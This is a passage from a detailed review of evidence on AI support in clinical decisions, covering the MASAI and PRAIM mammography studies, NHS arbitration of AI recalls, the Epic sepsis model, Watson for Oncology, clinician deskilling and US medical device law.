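With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the first 80,000 women's scans.

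Among those first 80,000 women, the increase in cancers found was only 20% (p = 0.052). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists grew used to the AI and trusted it more. But the later women had only about 150 cancers in total, so the change could also be due to chance.

### Non-inferiority and the 12% reduction

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. It suits a method with another advantage, such as needing fewer radiologists. In MASAI, the margin was 20% more interval cancers. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing the workload against the number of interval cancers, so the choice was partly a value judgment. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 350 extra interval cancers for every million women screened.

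The trial required the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates, AI group to control group, to lie below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group passed narrowly. The control group had 93 interval cancers, and the confidence interval corresponds to about 61 to 110 in the AI group. The trial would have failed if the upper limit had reached 112.

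The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The widely reported 12% reduction comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and a difference at least as large as the observed one would often arise by chance even if AI had no effect (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

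Some accounts of the trial omit this uncertainty. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases" and gives the 12% without a confidence interval. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

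The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of subtypes that tend to have a worse outlook (43 against 59) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Such cancers matter most, so these differences are encouraging, but they too are small enough to be due to chance.

### Are the extra cancers overdiagnosis?

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Including interval cancers, the total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers were presumably ones that standard screening would have found a round or two later. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused the woman problems in her lifetime,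 so treating them does only harm.

Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. If the AI group had had only 262 screen-detected cancers, like the control group, and the same 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%. About two thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the drop in interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

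The types of cancer give some idea of how many were worth finding. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are among the most likely to be harmless, and the number of the most common kind did not increase, with three found in each group. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, as the number found rose from 67 in the control group to 100 with AI.

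*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, says the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That is plausible for many of them, but the trial can't show it for the group as a whole. Later screening rounds could help, because if the AI only found cancers earlier, the control group's total should eventually catch up. But many Swedish regions already use AI, according to Lund University. If AI helps read the control group's next mammograms, it will find harmless cancers there too, and the totals could even out whether or not the extra cancers were harmless.

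### Which part of the AI support helped

MASAI tested several AI functions together. The AI determined how many people read each mammogram, marked suspicious areas and showed radiologists a score, and the highest scores came with an instruction to recall. The trial can't show how much each function contributed, because every radiologist in the AI group had all of them.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to be more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall those with low ones. The reasoning is sound if radiologists give the score the right weight, because cancer is hundreds of times as common at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 7.

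Triage is the least likely explanation for the extra cancers, since removing a second reader doesn't by itself help anyone find more. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), found that programmes using AI for triage detected almost the same number of cancers as standard double reading (ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07).

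A comparison with ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, suggests that the marks and visible scores may explain MASAI's larger gain. ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists could not see the AI's results when they read the mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI instead sent suspicious cases to a consensus discussion. Hernström and colleagues put the gain from one radiologist plus AI, compared with two radiologists, at 4 to 5% in that study and a similar Hungarian one. They suggest that MASAI's gain could be larger because its radiologists saw the AI's output during reading, or because the software was different. The true gap between the studies may also be smaller than it looks, since the lower end of MASAI's confidence interval is 9%. A trial that randomly switched the marks and scores on and off would be a much better test.

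### Why large losses in the laboratory could still fit

Lång and colleagues concluded that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false positives did not rise. That is good evidence that radiologists did not simply follow its warnings. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra high-risk label, despite the instruction. But the false-positive result provides little evidence on whether low scores falsely reassured radiologists and led them to miss cancers.

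Such misses were common in the laboratory, where Taib and colleagues' readers found only a little over half as many AI-missed cancers with the AI as without it. A loss of that size could have occurred in MASAI without showing in the overall results. In earlier studies, the same version of Transpara gave 87 to 90% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. If double reading finds 262 cancers, roughly 26 to 34 of them would have lower scores. Radiologists who missed nearly half of those would lose 12 to 15 cancers. As in the earlier break-even calculation, they would need to find 12 to 15 more among the high scores to make up for the loss, and MASAI's radiologists found 76 more overall.

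The real loss was probably smaller, because many cancers with a score of 8 or 9 still get a mark. Taib and colleagues compared the same readers with and without AI, whereas MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so MASAI can't show how AI changed one person's judgment.

Researchers could look for the loss directly by running the AI on the control group's mammograms and checking whether double reading found more of the low-scoring cancers. The AI did not analyse those mammograms during the trial, but Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's images to test newer software on them. Some missed cancers would also have grown too slowly to become interval cancers, and would be found only at the next screening.

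### What arbitrators do when AI replaces the second reader

British screening centres are considering a different arrangement, in which AI replaces the second reader and people settle the disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres in London. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. The AI was version 1.2 of a Google system, and several of the researchers work for Google.

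Warren and colleagues paired the first reader's original verdict with either the original second reader's or the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that required it under each centre's rules. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones before seeing the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks. Because the women had been screened years earlier, the researchers knew who had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening.

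| | Two humans, before arbitration | Human and AI, before arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

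(Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts.)

Before arbitration, the human and AI together recalled more than twice as many of the women whose cancers were found later as were recalled without AI. Arbitrators overruled most of those recalls, which removed most of the advantage. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, meeting the criterion for non-inferiority with a margin of 5 percentage points. Both figures are low because they include cancers missed at screening and found up to three years later.

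The arbitrators rejected the AI's recalls of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. The arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of healthy women. Accepting all the rejected recalls would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each woman who had cancer or later developed it.

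Some of the 93 recalls were also right only by luck, because the AI had marked the wrong place. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had not marked that location. An arbitrator who saw normal tissue in the AI's box was right about that tissue. In another 20 women, the AI had marked both the cancer and something harmless. The clearest losses were in the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer and the arbitrators still decided against recall.

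Earlier mammograms may explain some of those decisions. Arbitrators had them for about three quarters of the 93 women, and a shadow that has not changed in three years is usually harmless. The arbitrators knew that the AI could not compare current images with earlier ones. It also showed them boxes without scores, so they could not tell strong findings from borderline ones. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI for this work before. Warren and colleagues suggest adding earlier images and confidence values, and giving readers feedback on whether the AI's predictions were correct.

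Studies that stop before arbitration can therefore make AI look much more effective. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, replacing one reader with the AI raised the number of cancers detected by 18 to 20% before arbitration. After arbitration, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

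Arbitration also takes up some of the time the AI saves. The number of first and second readings fell by 46%, allowing for the women whose images the AI could not process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, although their published counts seem to give a saving closer to a third.

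The arbitrators' decisions did not affect any patient's care. In live screening, a pair could be more reluctant to overrule the AI because the woman might have cancer. They could also become more willing to overrule it after months of false alarms.

### Other randomised trials

In early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading with reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review of research up to 2025, found that only one randomised trial, with one AI system in one country, had shown an increase in cancers detected. The review's first priority for future research is to repeat such a trial in a second health system.

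ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish randomised trial, instead uses AI to select women for an extra MRI scan. Its researchers invited women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have the scan or not. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024) does not yet report the trial's main outcome, advanced breast cancer within 27 months. The approach might suit women like the 93 in London, since an MRI scan could settle a suspicion that arbitrators can't confirm on a mammogram.

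In March 2026, Warren and colleagues listed the UK's EDITH trial among the prospective trials still to come. In the United States, researchers have set up a randomised trial, PRISM, to compare mammogram reading with and without AI.

### Countries where one radiologist reads alone

A US trial is needed because MASAI's results don't transfer easily to single reading. Its control group had two radiologists per mammogram, and no group had one radiologist reading alone without AI. The benefit of AI could be larger in the United States, because one radiologist misses more cancers than two do. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

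The gain in cancer detection could also be smaller outside Sweden. In MASAI, two radiologists read the examinations that contained most of the cancers, but a US clinic that used the same software with a single radiologist would have no second reader for them. The Swedish radiologists also recalled only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Radiologists who recall many more women may already catch some of the cancers that the Swedish readers needed AI to find.

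The US breast radiologists Hall interviewed raise further doubts. Amy Patel points out that less experienced readers might get different results, and 14 of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Wendie Berg notes that the trial covered only one screening round, so the benefit may not last. She also says that US clinics are not reimbursed for the cost of AI. These clinics don't use second readings, so they could reduce the number of readings only by letting the AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which MASAI did not test.

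## Records from systems in routine use

Most hospitals adopt AI without randomising anyone, and researchers later compare clinicians who used it with clinicians who didn't, or the months before with the months after. These records cover real patients, with disease at its usual rate, over enough time for clinicians to get used to the software. They can also reveal problems that don't show up in a test set. When 12 NHS sites ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care, the data had shifted so much that the system needed new thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

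Such records can be misleading because clinicians and hospitals choose when to use AI. A radiologist who opens the software only for easy scans will seem to find few cancers with it. A hospital that installs new software may also have replaced its scanners or hired more staff in the same year.

### Older computer-aided detection

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. The programs marked spots that looked like cancer, mostly using image features that engineers chose by hand. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for CAD in 2001, and radiologists got $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used it, according to Works in Progress. By 2008, 74% of US mammograms had a CAD reading, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

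In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of about 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Radiologists at the seven clinics that had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) ordered 20% more biopsies with it but found no more cancer, and their overall accuracy fell. However, seven clinics is a small sample, and the radiologists were new to the software.

A larger study of later mammograms found no benefit either. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity and specificity were no better with CAD, although radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. In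 the most informative comparison, 107 radiologists read some mammograms each way, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Differences between patients could still have affected this result, because a radiologist might have had CAD at one clinic and not at another.

In a commentary on these results, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD. The Hospitalist published an adapted version, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. Medicare ended its extra payment for CAD in 2018.

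Works in Progress reports that in a 2004 experiment, 20 breast screening specialists using CAD found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while a second group without it found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had not marked. The article cites this as evidence that doctors defer to software more in the clinic than in the laboratory, but the result came from an experiment.

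Current AI is much more accurate than CAD, so we can infer little about today's products from CAD's failure. But the CAD case shows how late the evidence can come. Lehman and colleagues published their results 17 years after the FDA approved CAD, by which time most US radiologists had been using it for years.

### How German radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme, is one of the largest records of current AI in use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers mammograms from 461,818 women, which 119 radiologists at 12 sites read between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

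Two radiologists read each examination, and each could use either their usual viewer or one with AI. The AI group contains the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. For 152,970 of these women, only one radiologist used it.

The software tagged 57% of all examinations as normal, classed 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the rest unclassified. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their list of cases before opening the mammogram. For highly suspicious cases, the software used what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist read the mammogram first, and an alert with a suggested location appeared only if she judged it unsuspicious. She could then accept or reject the alert.

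During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer could not, for some time, enlarge all four images together, and because a suspicious case was easier to discuss if everyone had marked it in the same software. The switching left more of the cancers in the control group, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis.

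To see how large the distortion could be, suppose two radiologists read 10,000 examinations, of which 60 show cancer and 6,000 are tagged normal. They use the AI viewer for 90% of the examinations tagged normal and 30% of the other 4,000, which include all the cancers. The AI has no effect on how many cancers they find.

| | AI viewer | Usual viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 5,400 | 600 |
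| Not tagged normal | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Cancers found | 18 | 42 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 after weighting | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The last row uses overlap weighting, which Eisemann and colleagues chose after testing several methods in a simulation. For each examination, they estimated the probability $e$ that it would be in the AI group, based on who read it and whether it had a normal tag. Examinations in the AI group are weighted by $1-e$ and those in the control group by $e$. In the example, the 1,200 untagged examinations in the AI viewer get a weight of 0.7 and count as 840. The 2,800 in the usual viewer get a weight of 0.3 and also count as 840. Both groups now have the same mix of cases, so the false difference disappears.

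### What PRAIM found

Weighting changed the study's results substantially:

| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. In the unadjusted data, they found about 8% more cancers and recalled 16% more women.

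The example explains why the unadjusted figures understate the gain in cancers detected, but it can't explain the recall rates. Reading more normal examinations in the AI viewer should have made recalls look less common in the AI group, yet they looked more common. This must come mainly from differences between radiologists, some of whom recall many more women than others. The claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends heavily on how well the analysis adjusted for those differences.

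Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a placebo intervention, which should have shown no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. In the published counts, the software classed 3.7% of examinations without a normal tag as highly suspicious in the AI group, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The weighting should have removed most of this small imbalance if it reflects differences between sites; otherwise, the AI group had slightly more cancers to find. Adjusting for the women's age, breast density and screening round did not change the main result.

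The benefit also depends on which cancers the radiologists found. The increase of one cancer per 1,000 women consisted of 0.6 per 1,000 for ductal carcinoma in situ and 0.4 per 1,000 for invasive cancer, and the invasive increase could be chance (−0.2 to 1.0). As in MASAI, some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help show whether the AI found dangerous cancers earlier.

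### Alerts and normal tags

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts to radiologists who had just judged a mammogram unsuspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the whole estimated gain. The second radiologist could have caught some of these cancers without the alert, and one reader's suspicion is enough to send a case to a consensus meeting. Eisemann and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

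Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected had correctly flagged cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years, which should show whether the radiologists were mostly right to reject the alerts.

The normal tag allows a rough check for false reassurance. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36, so 16 may have gone unnoticed because of the tag. But the numbers are small and unadjusted, and chance could just about explain the difference. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag (12 per 1,000 versus 11), which does not suggest careless reading. Even if the tag caused 16 misses, the safety net probably made up for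 them.

Extra cancers are easier to count when AI is used only after the radiologists have finished. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a service in which AI acted as an additional reader after double reading and sent some examinations for another human review. This increased early detection by 5 to 13%, with very few extra recalls. Because the radiologists had already made their decisions, the gain does not depend on which cases they chose to read with AI. But it combines the effect of the AI with that of an extra human review.

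### General radiologists in the United States

General radiologists read about 70% of US screening mammograms and find fewer cancers than breast specialists. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) presented evidence that AI can close this gap. The researchers, who published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026, compared 60 general radiologists and 35 specialists before and after five US practices introduced software from DeepHealth in 2022.

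In *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, Hall (2026) reports that general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI software. Specialists' rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76, which was not statistically significant. General radiologists also recalled more women with the software, 10.4% compared with 9.06% before. That is about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

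The practices introduced AI software and an extra review by specialists at the same time, so these results do not show that AI alone brought general radiologists up to the specialists' level. The software marked suspicious areas and rated each examination. If a radiologist decided not to recall a woman whose rating was above a threshold, a selected breast specialist reviewed the images. A specialist who agreed with the AI contacted the first radiologist, who made the final decision. Some of the extra cancers credited to general radiologists were therefore ones that a specialist had pointed out to them.

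Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, which covers the same deployment, that the specialists looked again at 8% of all examinations. Detection across all the radiologists rose by 21.6%. Louis and colleagues could not separate the effect of the marks from that of the second look. Seven of the paper's nine authors are DeepHealth employees or shareholders, and the other two are consultants to the company.

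The first comparison period ran from September 2021 to May 2022 and the second from August to December 2022, so other changes could also have affected detection. A general change should have raised the specialists' rate too, but it rose only slightly, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Specialists might still gain from AI in other settings. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports a retrospective study of more than 100,000 examinations in which breast radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

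The practices had no data on missed cancers. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might also have changed how readily they recalled women because they knew a specialist would check suspicious cases. These results do not show how much benefit would remain at a hospital that had the software but no breast specialists to make those checks.

### The Epic sepsis model

Outside imaging, the best-known documented failure of a system in use involved a sepsis alarm from Epic, whose electronic records software many US hospitals use. The alarm's model repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis developed in 7% of those stays.

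The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers tested, it would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. An alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas a flag in the earlier mammography example multiplied the odds of cancer by 16. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both identified by the model and not given antibiotics in time.

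Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to about 0.5, no better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. The model was apparently picking up signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. If so, a clinician who treats an alert as independent evidence gives her own suspicion too much weight.

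*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that clinicians can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use did not expose the model's poor overall performance. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had rebuilt the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the newer version, whose accuracy may differ from one hospital to another.

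### Why clinicians override alerts

Clinicians who receive many poor alerts learn to dismiss them. Most of the evidence concerns simple rules that warn about problems with a prescription, such as a drug allergy or a dangerous combination. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

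A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are ignoring good advice. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
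|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts about equally often, although the kidney alerts were usually right and the allergy alerts were usually not worth following. They may have been dismissing alerts out of habit. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that the odds of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit.

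PRAIM's radiologists rejected 52% of the safety net's alerts, which is similar to the overall rejection rate for prescription alerts. But these alerts interrupted them in fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Rare alerts of that quality probably have a better chance of keeping clinicians' attention.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult is a safety net for whole consultations. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it with GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI. The software checks the clinician's notes at several points in a visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. The clinician can choose whether to open a yellow response. She must view a red one, but she still makes the decision.

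Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. They randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, to the two groups. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of PRAIM, where radiologists chose which cases to read with AI. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of the visits for mistakes.

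Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that using it at every Penda visit would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The clinics had to actively encourage clinicians to respond to the alerts, so a hospital that installs a similar tool without doing this may see less benefit.

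The reviewers read the clinicians' notes but did not see the patients. Errors in recording the patient's history fell by 32%, more than any other kind, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which supplied the model. Penda later began a randomised trial with PATH, a global health organisation, to provide the evidence on patient effects that this study lacks.

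### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals in several countries without such evidence. IBM had developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into three groups: recommended, to consider and not recommended.

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared it with a panel of specialists in Bangalore on 638 breast cancer cases. In 93% of cases, the panel's choice was a treatment the system recommended or listed for consideration. High agreement is reassuring about safety, but a system that always agrees with doctors cannot improve their decisions. When the two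 disagree, a study of agreement can't show whose choice would have been better for the patient.

In July 2018, STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system on a small number of invented cases for each cancer, and its advice reflected their preferences. In one example, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a hypothetical lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. The reporting did not establish that the system had harmed anyone.

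IBM later stopped selling the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business. The case is little evidence about the accuracy of today's LLMs, which work very differently. But treatment advice is still hard to evaluate. The vignette trials also measure agreement with experts, because they score answers against a panel's scoring guide.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

The studies so far compare clinicians with and without AI, but regular use might also change how well they work without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. AI can mark likely polyps on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share found to have an adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the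 share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it in late 2021. The 19 experienced doctors who performed them found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

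A plausible explanation is that the doctors lost the habit of searching carefully. They are less likely to have lost knowledge, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and the study covered only a few months. But they may also have been more rushed or tired, because the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

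Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. In the randomised trials, AI raised detection by 9 to 14 points. Either the doctors' own searching had worsened so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in both groups.

*Augmentation or erosion?* looked for studies of how clinicians perform without AI after having used it. Of the nine studies it appraised in detail, only the Polish one tested this. Its author selected studies by judgment, so he could have left out a test in radiology. PRAIM's records could provide such a test, because many of its radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI. Researchers could check whether these radiologists' detection without AI fell as they gained experience with it, although radiologists who use AI often may differ from those who rarely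 do.

Clinicians might also learn from AI. At Penda, the share of visits that initially triggered a red signal fell over time among clinicians who could see the signals, which suggests that they began to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. A tool that explains an error after the clinician has decided may teach more than one that shows the answer while she is still looking for it, but no trial has compared the two.

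### Comparing the records with the experiments

Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts two studies that *Radiology* published a week apart in July 2026. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, radiologists found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. In McCabe and colleagues' records, general radiologists found more cancers. Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, says the results differ because of who was reading the scans alongside the AI.

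Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from their designs. McCabe and colleagues counted all the cancers that radiologists found, most of which the AI had probably flagged, and their figures include a specialist's second look. Both results can be true, as the earlier break-even calculation showed.

Experiments and records from routine use both show that clinicians reject a lot of advice, including good advice. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected half of their alerts, and those in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment moved only part of the way towards the AI's predictions. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that software can falsely reassure clinicians. The evidence for this from older CAD studies and PRAIM's normal tags is less clear than the experimental evidence, because hospitals seldom learn promptly about cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed.

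The records are more encouraging about letting clinicians decide first than the Milan experiment was. In PRAIM, the safety net was an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had cleared a mammogram the software rated highly suspicious. Such an alert can cause an unnecessary recall, but it can't persuade a radiologist to dismiss a cancer she has already found. PRAIM did not test the safety net alone, because Vara's software also tagged some examinations as normal before the radiologist decided. A screening programme could test it alone by hiding the normal tag from a random half of its radiologists and comparing how many cancers each half finds among the examinations the software classes as normal.

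## What medical device law requires

Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology both reached many hospitals before outsiders had tested them properly. Whether a company must show a regulator evidence before selling such software depends mainly on whether the law treats it as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software on the grounds that a clinician can check its reasoning. EU law has no such exemption, but it also relies on clinicians to catch some errors.

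### The four criteria in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support is not a device if it meets all four criteria set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In plainer words:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
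2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the government can also bring exempt software back under device law if the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

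Software that analyses a medical image always fails the first criterion, no matter how simple the analysis is or how clearly the software explains it. The FDA counts enhancing a scan, measuring something on it and marking a suspected nodule as analysis. It also treats an ordinary photograph as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose.

A radiologist's written report is medical information. Software can suggest follow-up based on the words "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present" (the FDA's example) without failing the first criterion. If it based the same suggestion on the mammogram itself, it would be a device.

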